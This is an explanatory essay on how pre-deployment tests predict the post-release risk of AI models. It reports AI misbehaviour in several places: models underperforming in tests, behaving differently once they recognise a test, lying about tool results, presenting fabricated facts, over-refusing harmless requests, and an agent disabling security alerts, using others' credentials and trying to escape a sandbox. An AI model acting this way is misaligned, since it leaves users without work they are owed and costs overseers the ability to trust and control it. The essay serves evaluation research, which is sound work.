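# Combining pre-deployment evaluations to predict AI deployment risk

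## Pre-release tests as predictors of risk

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that an AI model's developer, or an outside group with access, runs on the model before release. Every major AI laboratory now publishes such tests before deploying a new model, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes, and regulators have begun to treat the results as their main empirical evidence. The documentation for one release can cover dozens of tests, many of which measure much the same thing. The people who decide whether to release a model want to forecast what it will do once the public has it, so they need to know how much each test adds to the forecast beyond the others. Mostly they don't know, because few researchers have checked combinations of tests against what happened after release. Psychologists have already worked out the statistics for this problem for tests on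 people, chiefly in clinics and in hiring.

### The kinds of test

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can answer questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. Many are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, which evaluators use to compare models. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives a user or oversteps its instructions. Other tests check whether safeguards (trained refusals and filters) stop harmful use. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and try to get past those safeguards or provoke other failures. Uplift studies compare how far people get on a task with and without the model.

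CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer that these tests are all proxies. To assess whether a model would help with a biological attack, for example, evaluators measure its accuracy on virology questions or the time a participant needs to draft a plan, rather than the outcome of a real attack.

Some proxies are also better than others for comparing models. A benchmark stays the same from one model to the next. A red team adapts to the system in front of it, which is its strength, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that the team's make-up, instructions and number of attack rounds can all change the result. The results of trials with human participants can also depend on more than the model. In a January 2024 RAND study on planning biological attacks, cited by CSET, differences in participants'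 expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was.

### Validity, R² and the gain from a second test

Checking whether a test predicts anything requires an outcome to compare it with, such as a measured rate of misbehaviour, an incident or a harm after release. Psychologists call this the criterion. The table gives three test scores and an outcome for six invented models. Tests A and B measure the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered in two different question sets. Test C measures the percentage of office tasks in which the model went beyond its instructions. The outcome is the number of cases of misbehaviour per million conversations after release.

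| Model | Test A | Test B | Test C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 64 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 11 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 36 | 10 | 18 |
| 4 | 40 | 46 | 30 | 14 |
| 5 | 50 | 41 | 30 | 18 |
| 6 | 60 | 63 | 66 | 40 |

The validity of a test is the correlation between its scores and the outcome, across models. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the models lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when the outcome shows no straight-line tendency to rise or fall with the score, and negative when high scores go with low outcomes. Scores here follow the convention that higher means more risk, so a useful test has a positive validity. (Many published safety benchmarks run the other way, and an analyst has to flip them before combining anything.)

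Test A has a validity of 0.72. Its R², the share of the variation in the outcome that it predicts, is 51%. Someone with no test results could only guess the average, 20 cases, for every model, and the squared errors of that guess add up to 544. Predicting from the best straight line through the Test A scores reduces that total to 264, a fall of 51%. For a single test, R² equals the validity squared.

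Test B has a validity of 0.67 and predicts 45% of the variation, while Test C has a validity of 0.37 and predicts 14%. A and B are the two best tests individually, but together they predict 51%, the same as A alone. B is closely correlated with A (0.93), and the part of B that A doesn't account for is unrelated to the outcome. A and C together predict 65%, because C is unrelated to A and everything it adds is new. Even B and C together predict more than A and B, at 59%. The improvement in prediction from adding a test to those already in use is called its incremental validity. The gain from adding B is exactly zero only because these numbers are invented, and six models are too few to estimate such figures, but strong tests that add little are fairly common in real data.

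Evidence that a test predicts the outcome does not establish that adding the test improves the prediction. The improvement also depends on which tests are already included. B adds nothing once A is included, but A adds about 6 percentage points when B is included first.

The value of a second evaluation also depends on how the scores are combined. The percentages above come from regression, which picks the weights that best fit the outcomes. If a developer instead adds the scores of A and B, the sum has a validity of 0.70, slightly lower than that of A alone. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017), a paper on hiring tests, showed that a second predictor can add nothing, or even make predictions worse, when employers weight all scores equally or set a separate pass mark for each. Checking each AI evaluation against its own threshold is much like setting separate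 pass marks.

### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that is not random measurement error. If a developer runs the same test twice on the same models and their ranking changes, much of the difference between their scores is noise. Noise cannot predict anything, so low reliability limits how valid a test can be.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six frontier models in four deployment configurations on benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Switching identical items between multiple-choice and open-ended form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. This would not make prediction worse if every model shifted by the same amount, because the correlation would not change. A more worrying result is that the reliability of a composite score combining the four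 benchmarks could be anywhere from zero to 0.879. That range is too wide to show that the composite is unreliable, and six models were probably too few to narrow it much. Because of this uncertainty, the paper advises against basing deployment decisions on a single composite score.

Unreliable tests also produce misleading gains. If two noisy tests measure the same trait, adding the second will often improve the prediction just by averaging out some of the noise in the first. A researcher may then conclude that the second test captures something new. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) reports simulations of this situation in which the usual regression methods led to such false conclusions very often, in some cases nearly 100% of the time. Large samples made the problem worse. The gain is still real for someone who only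 wants a better forecast, but a developer might get it more easily by running the first test again with more prompts.

### Sechrest's requirement

Horst (1951), at the Educational Testing Service, showed how to calculate, without waiting for outcome data, the validity that an experimental test would need to improve an existing set of tests. In 1963 the psychologist Lee Sechrest proposed that any test meant for practical use should be required to have incremental validity. He thought predicting better than chance was too easy a standard, and that a test should improve on what the tester already has or can easily get, such as a short case history, simple biographical facts or a brief interview. He suggested that it should ideally beat simpler and cheaper tests as well. For a new AI model, the nearest equivalents to these baselines would be its predecessor's record, its general capability and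 the benchmarks the developer runs anyway.

Forty years later, *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) reviewed the field's response and found that most of it had been slow. The first systematic review of clinical research, by Howard Garb in 1984, found only 32 usable studies, and no one had made the comparison for many common tests. Biographical data and the MMPI, a long-established personality questionnaire, were among the kinds of information that did well in particular settings. Adding videotapes of an interview to the transcripts did not improve validity, and results for the Rorschach inkblots were inconsistent.

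Hiring has the best record of combining tests to predict outcomes, because employers have clear outcomes to measure and money at stake. Hunsley and Meyer cite a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter in which tests of general mental ability had a validity of 0.51 for job performance. Adding a work sample, where the applicant does a piece of the job, raised the validity to 0.63 and R² from 26% to 40%. These figures rest on decades of studies of people in jobs, and nothing comparable exists for AI models, so they illustrate how much a worthwhile second test can add but should not serve as an estimate for AI evaluations.

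Most second tests fall between that and the useless Test B. Hunsley and Meyer give an example in which one test predicts 15% of the variation in the outcome, another predicts 20%, and the two together predict 24%. The second test therefore adds 9 points, while the other 11 of its 20 points, or 55%, duplicate the first. Whether 9 points are worth having depends on what the second test costs, and they offer no universal threshold. They also relay a warning that a valid test may improve predictions of rare events, but the gain is likely to be extremely small. This warning applies to serious harms from AI models if those harms are rare.

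Two of their cautions apply to AI with little change. The first is that agreement between tests can mislead. Clinicians like to see several results agree, but if the results come from essentially the same source, the agreement gives "little more than an unwarranted sense of security". Ten question sets that all ask a model for recipes it should refuse to give could falsely reassure a release committee in the same way.

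The outcome should also be measured independently of the test. If teachers rate their pupils' intelligence after seeing the pupils' test scores, the ratings will agree with the test and make it look more valid than it is. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by using the same automated grader to mark the test and to count misbehaviour after release. The grader's errors would affect both the test scores and the misbehaviour counts, and a rival test with a different grader would look worse than it is.

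A test that improves a statistical prediction may not improve the decisions of people who read its results, because people don't combine scores as consistently as regression does. Sometimes the results do help. In a 1981 experiment that Hunsley and Meyer describe, six hospital residents diagnosed thirteen patients more accurately when they also had the MMPI results. Release decisions involve human judgement too, and a similar experiment, in which only some reviewers see a given evaluation, would be fairly easy to run.

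### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.), which draws on more than 100 experts and on evidence published before December 2025, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before deployment do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Benchmarks tend to overstate usefulness. In one study the report cites, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human repair before a real project could use it.

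Pre-release tests can overstate or understate risk. Some benchmarks fail to measure the ability in their title, for example because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Experiments have also found models underperforming in tests, which hides a capability, and models increasingly recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. No set of tests covers every way a model can fail. For example, researchers got past the safety training of some models just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

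When researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so the benchmarks had almost no validity for these errors across that group of models. Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that some harms surface only in deployment. The result also supports a more hopeful reading. The researchers found the errors with their own tests, so a different kind of test could have added a great deal, while another standard benchmark would have added nothing.

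None of this shows how strongly test results correlate with deployment risk. "Does not reliably predict" could describe a correlation of 0.2 or 0.5, and the difference matters a lot to someone deciding on a release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless and focuses on the question of which claims a given result can support. That seems the better question, though the answer depends on how closely the test resembles the product. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, an August 2026 audit, found that output changes with modality and with access to search. A pass rate from one setting is therefore weak evidence about a product that people use in several.

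Developers often select test prompts because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. This is sensible for finding the worst a model can do, but it is a poor way to learn how often ordinary users will encounter misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives this as one reason why traditional evaluation results may correlate poorly with behaviour after release.

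## What happens after release, and how well tests forecast it

Evaluators could use tests to predict the production rate, which is how often a given misbehaviour occurs in real use of a released model, or the number of reported incidents. Realised harm, meaning what people actually suffered, matters most.

### Choosing an outcome

Realised harm is also the hardest to measure. Serious harms are rare, they may be discovered months later, and it is often unclear whether they would have happened without the model. Incidents are easier to count, but the count depends on how many people use the model and how hard people look for problems. A popular model could easily collect more reports than an obscure one that causes incidents twice as often per use.

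Production rates avoid much of this, because a developer can sample conversations at random and calculate the share that went wrong. But they don't measure severity, since a mild case and a disastrous one in the same category each count once.

No one can read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so developers have a language model grade them. The grader's mistakes matter most when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 10,000. It will flag 19 replies, about half of them false alarms. If a second model misbehaves twice as often, the grader will flag 28, so that model will look only about 1.5 times as bad. These numbers are invented, but several of the rates OpenAI has published for ChatGPT are close to 10 per 100,000.

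For some harms, the grader has no agreed right answer to match. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks in universities and companies. One of them, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm in their own field. He needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation to get his experts to agree. Another thought that safety is subjective. If so, any single rate of harm depends on whose judgement the developer adopts.

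The interviews also suggest a reason so few people have checked tests against outcomes. The benchmark developers often didn't know whether anyone was using their work. Those in industry told Li and colleagues that their own safety evaluations relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. So the people who build the tests often don't see the outcomes, although five interviews can't show how common this is.

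Even a perfectly graded rate would change over time, because people change what they ask for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tracked weekly rates in ChatGPT and found that the typical category varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, although the largest changes were between models. Some of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Safeguards also complicate measurement, because a filter that blocks a harmful action hides what the model would have done without it, as OpenAI pointed out in a December 2026 post on measuring alignment.

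The small number of models is harder to fix. Estimating a test's validity takes many models, and a developer may release only four comparable ones in a year. With a million conversations, the developer can measure each model's rate quite precisely but still has only four data points for estimating validity.

Counting failures only from release can also miss those that happen during internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access while it built new evaluations. In another case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. OpenAI's adversarial audits found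 models using other people's credentials and trying to escape a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. For a model that can act on a company's own systems, the count should probably start when the first employee gets access.

### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI researchers developed deployment simulation to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in production. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off just after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking checked the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the two rates. They also ran an automated audit of the simulated replies to look for misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track.

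*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers four releases (the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. The team excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, traffic from outside developers' software and the coding agent Codex, so the rates describe fairly ordinary chat. The 20 categories included disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool had returned. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

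The same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so its errors can make the forecasts look better than they are. The study therefore shows how well simulation predicts the grader's later verdicts. The team had validated its graders earlier, but for deceptive behaviour the graders often depend on the model's written reasoning accurately reflecting its intentions.

The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered its forecasts and statistical tests by filing them publicly on 6 March 2026. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

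### Getting the direction right

A release committee would at least like to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared how well simulation and OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted this. Challenging Prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 changes from one model to the next. The production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these, and simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, while Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Across all 27 changes, simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

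Much of the gap of 12 to 7 comes from one category, extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the Challenging Prompts on extremism, so these prompts could not predict a change in either direction, and the researchers scored each tie as a miss. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The ties are still a weakness of Challenging Prompts, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between the models.

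The team forecast production rates from Challenging Prompts by fitting a line for each category, log *q* = α log *x* + β, where *x* is the share of unsafe answers on the test and *q* is the production rate. Each line was based on only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers on the test, and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. Simulation was closer to the actual rate in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047), but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* cautions against treating this as confirmation, because the team corrected an error in the fit after seeing the outcomes.

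Across 60 combinations of category and release, the study's forecast and actual rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high mostly because some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others, and anyone who knows last year's rates already knows which ones. It is not a validity coefficient calculated across models. For GPT-5.4, the rates in the paper's appendix give a correlation across 20 categories of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that just copies GPT-5.2's rates.

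### The previous model's rate

A developer that already monitors production can forecast a new model's rates by copying the previous model's, with no extra work. The researchers rightly included this baseline, which is the kind Sechrest asked for, and simulation did not beat it on the preregistered measure.

That measure was the negative log-likelihood. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* replies, the score is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N*, and a lower score means the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. To get a *p*-value, the team considered every way of swapping the two methods' scores within categories. Simulation did at least as well as it actually had in 66% of these arrangements (*p* = 0.66), so this test provides no evidence that simulation forecasts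 better overall.

The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Fabricated facts" means presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't. "Confirmation hacking" means asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task.

| Category | Actual GPT-5.2 rate | Simulation forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
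| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools roughly tripled, and simulation forecast this almost exactly. Its forecast for fabricated facts was badly wrong, while the old rate was fairly close to the actual one. These two categories nearly cancel out in the overall score. Most of simulation's remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had run a search. Simulation forecast that this would almost disappear, but the actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

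Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective run showed that the automated audit would have caught it before that release. A method can evidently discover a misbehaviour and still be very bad at predicting how often it will occur in a later model.

The researchers traced their largest errors by having GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the production rates, but theirs often didn't, so the main fault lay in the simulated environment rather than in the use of conversations with an older model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* estimates that with a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the fault came from a mismatch between their sampling software and the production version. They say they have since fixed the mismatch,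 but only new blind forecasts can show whether the fix worked.

Simulation did better where rates had changed. It was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the old rate is bound to be wrong where rates changed and nearly right where they didn't. The developer also can't tell in advance which categories will change, so it can't use simulation for those and the old rate for the rest. Still, being closer in 8 of the 11 changed categories is useful, because always predicting "no change" would never give any warning about a new model.

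### What the forecasts predict together

This kind of comparison shows which predictor does best, but a developer can use the simulation, the old rates and the Challenging Prompts together. As with the invented tests A, B and C, how well each predictor does alone doesn't show how much it adds to the others. Measuring that would require combining the forecasts into one prediction and checking how much better it did. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* does not report a combined forecast, even in its appendices.

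The appendices contain enough data for a rough test of the simplest combination, the plain average of the simulated rate and the old rate in each category. On the preregistered measure, summed over the 20 categories and adjusted so that a forecast matching every rate exactly loses 0 points, simulation loses about 235 points, the old rates lose about 171, and their average loses about 123 (one point is 0.00001 on the original scale). On this measure, an average never loses more than the midpoint of its two parts' losses, about 203 here, but it doesn't always beat the better part.

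The average is more accurate than either forecast because the two tend to make their large errors in different categories. It is still more accurate without the three categories that have the largest errors, which are fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking. This calculation was made after the fact, from rounded figures for a single release, so it is weak evidence about the next model. But it suggests that a method less accurate than the old rates can still improve the forecast when averaged with them.

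Challenging Prompts look less promising as an addition to simulation. Simulation got the direction wrong in 7 of the 27 changes, and Challenging Prompts got it right in only 2 of those 7. In both cases, the production rate barely changed (by factors of 1.2 and 1.1). Challenging Prompts may still help find the worst that a model can do, which average rates don't measure.

### Forecasts without private data

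Outside researchers, who can't use ChatGPT's private logs, can simulate a deployment from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older models. When the OpenAI team used 100,000 of these conversations as starting points, the forecasts missed by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the forecasts were right about which would do better, where guessing would be right in 50%.

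*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The overall correlation with production rates was 0.65 on pooled data, which has the same problem as the 0.91. The paper also ranked the models within each category, once by WildChat rate and once by production rate, and the average rank correlation was 0.57 across 18 categories. This comes closer to a validity than anything else in the two studies, since it measures whether the models that look worse in the test are worse in use. However, each ranking had at most five models, so the figure for any single category means very little, and all five models came from one company.

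WildChat was least accurate at predicting behaviour connected with agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. For six such categories, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the others. A few very large errors probably account for that figure, because the mean error across all the misaligned behaviours was a factor of 3.6. Short chats from 2023 contain few long tasks with tools, so this kind of failure has little chance to occur in them.

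Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Hiding it from the grader raised the mean error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense, since it is hard to detect that an answer hides uncertainty without the reasoning that expresses it.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

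A sample can't show much about events too rare to appear in it. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing a case. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to extrapolate from smaller samples instead.

A query that fails to produce harmful output once may succeed on a later attempt. The researchers therefore define a query's elicitation probability *p* as the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour. A test can measure small values of *p* even when no harmful output has yet appeared. They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ decreases roughly linearly, as *a*ψ + *b*. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and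 extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least 1%. The scores at these two points are −1.93 and −1.53, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.41. Going from 1,000 test queries to 100,000 takes two more tenfold increases, which raise the score to −0.72. The developer should therefore expect the worst query in 100,000 to elicit the behavior about 13% of the time.

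Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Forecasts for the single riskiest query were that accurate in 72% of cases across all their settings. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of these forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

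The "deployment" in these experiments was a larger batch of queries from the same generator, not a real release. So the method accounts for real use involving many more queries than a test, but assumes they are the same kind of query. Deployment simulation has roughly the opposite strengths, since its conversations are realistic but too few to reveal very rare failures. Combining the two methods seems an obvious next step, but neither paper tries it.

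### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make test results differ from later behaviour even when the questions are well chosen, and it may distort many tests at once. The deployment-simulation researchers measured it in several ways on GPT-5.2, first by asking a separate copy of the model to judge whether conversations were real or tests. The copy labelled as tests about 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those in each group of traditional evaluations. It seemed to recognise most of the traditional evaluations by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

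A model that could identify a test if asked may not be thinking about it while it works. The researchers therefore also searched the chain of thought for places where the model explicitly stated that it was in an alignment evaluation. Such statements occurred in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) and 1.2% of tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

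OpenAI researchers use the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised, outside the task's own scenario. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones. In traditional evaluations, it ranged from 0.84% on a set of technical questions to 76% on the reward-hacking tests.

These results strongly favour simulation, but the conditions were easy because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. Another developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) made a similar comparison between test and deployment conversations and found normal levels of stated awareness of being tested, except on its jailbreak test, which tries to get past the model's safeguards. The report warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

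Agents are harder to simulate realistically because the simulation has to invent what each tool would have returned. To simulate internal use of Codex, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used another language model to generate the tool results. When that model had no further help, a judge picked the simulated version as the real one only 11.6% of the time. With access to the original conversation, the matching code and records of past tool calls, this rose to 49.5%, about what would be expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI still warned in December 2026 that inconsistencies in simulated tool results can reveal that a situation is artificial, and that newer models are better at spotting them.

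In an OpenAI study published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings when acting as agents in a test and in roughly similar situations from real Codex use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that a model will behave well in tests and badly after release. The models mentioned being evaluated in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

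A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. According to Infobae, runs in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. The success rate was only 22.8% when the model guessed that the test was about prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. In those runs, the model presumably took the warning for part of the attack and ignored it. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the wrong guess caused the failures.

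A test that misestimates performance in production can still be useful if its error is about the same for every model. Here the errors differed by as much as 27 points, so any single correction would be off by at least 13 points for one of the models. OpenAI nevertheless reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in production, and concludes that the test was still useful for comparing them.

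Its summary doesn't give the size of that correlation, which would be very uncertain with only six models. All six also came from one developer. If each new version improves at most things, almost any test whose scores improve over time will correlate with better behaviour in production, even a test that has little to do with warnings. A more demanding check would compare how well the warnings test and the previous version's production record predict a new version's behaviour.

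## How much AI evaluations overlap

The overlap between two tests is the correlation between their scores across models. Measuring it requires only test scores, not data on deployment outcomes, so researchers can study dozens of models at once, and several teams did so in 2026. Most of these teams score tests so that higher means safer, which doesn't change the correlation as long as both tests are scored in the same direction.

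### Four causes of overlap

Two tests can overlap because they have similar content, depend on the same underlying trait, or use the same method, or because the models or data behind their scores have a common origin. The cause matters because repeating the same questions wastes money, while an error shared by both tests can give the same wrong result twice.

Overlap in content is the easiest kind to inspect. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared the prompts in five public safety datasets. They converted each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, then grouped prompts with similar embeddings. The prompts fell into six fairly distinct groups, with themes such as hate, self-harm, illegal weapons and privacy. One dataset concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm.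 The median prompt was 55 to 136 characters long in three datasets and over 700 in the other two.

Bennion and colleagues compared texts rather than model scores, so their results can't show whether a model that fails on one dataset will also fail on another. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed answers to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, and found that refusals followed essentially one pattern across very different harms, with models that refused one kind of request tending to refuse the others. A developer may therefore learn very little from adding a new topic to its refusal tests.

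The most familiar underlying trait is general capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which capability tests had average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 with each other. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety tests with general capability across dozens of models and found that many were highly correlated with it and with the computing power used in training. The title refers to the danger that developers will present gains in capability as progress in safety. A safety test that is highly correlated with capability may still predict misbehaviour, but a developer that already knows how capable its model is will learn little from running it.

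A test's method includes its question format, its grader and how easily a model can recognise it as a test. If the same grader mistakes polite evasion for refusal in two tests, evasive models will look safe in both. Errors like this raise the correlation between the tests without making either one more valid.

Models tend to score alike when they descend from the same base model or when the same developer trained them in the same way. If one developer trains its models to refuse a lot and another doesn't, almost any refusal test will separate the two groups, and twenty models may provide little more evidence than two about how much the tests overlap. Test questions that leak into training data can have a similar effect by raising the same models' scores on several tests.

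*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of agent-safety tests, suggests that a model's results depend a lot on its developer. After adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in models' ranks on a test of blackmail and leaking, and more than half on a jailbreak test. The comparison included only seven developers, and the knowledge tests may have missed other differences in ability.

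### How factor analysis works

Eight tests have 28 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret one by one. Factor analysis checks whether a few unobserved quantities, called factors, could have produced all these correlations. Each test has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the test's scores rise or fall with that factor.

Suppose three tests depend on a single factor, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.7. The correlation between any two should be the product of their loadings, which gives 0.72, −0.63 and −0.56. If the real correlations are close to these, one factor is enough. If they aren't, the analyst adds a second factor and checks again. Adding factors always improves the fit, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. Under a common rule, parallel analysis, they keep a factor only if it is stronger than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

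Researchers name each factor based on which tests load on it. The analysis can't show why tests overlap, because a shared grader can produce a factor just as a shared trait can.

### Three factors in eight safety tests

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind so far. The researchers collected answers from 192 models to about 5,000 questions in eight safety benchmarks, and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data.

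They first gave each model a score on each benchmark using item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. The probability that a model gives the safe answer to a question is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's score, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. A model whose score equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering safely. The discrimination measures how sharply that chance rises with the score, and it varied about tenfold within each benchmark. A plain pass rate ignores this and counts every question equally.

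One factor explained 47% of the variation in the eight sets of scores and fitted the correlations badly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The evidence for the third is weaker because some of their criteria for choosing the number of factors supported two, and they conclude firmly only that there are at least two.

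Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both measure whether models refuse harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. That is close to the correlation between tests A and B in the invented example. A developer that has run one can largely predict how the other will rank its models.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores both correlate negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on either HarmBench or SORRY-Bench account for about half of the variation in OR-Bench-Hard scores. For predicting harmful answers, a strong negative correlation is as much of an overlap as a positive one, because regression can give the test a negative weight. An over-refusal test still complements a refusal test for a developer that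 cares about usefulness.

The three factors also correspond to three types of grader. Language models graded all four benchmarks in the refusal-strictness group. The two contextual-harm benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, used string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer. The truthfulness pair, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, used smaller specialised models. The name "truthfulness" fits this pair poorly, since Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse. The factors may therefore partly reflect the graders rather than the models' behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could check this by regrading all the saved answers with a single grader, without rerunning any model.

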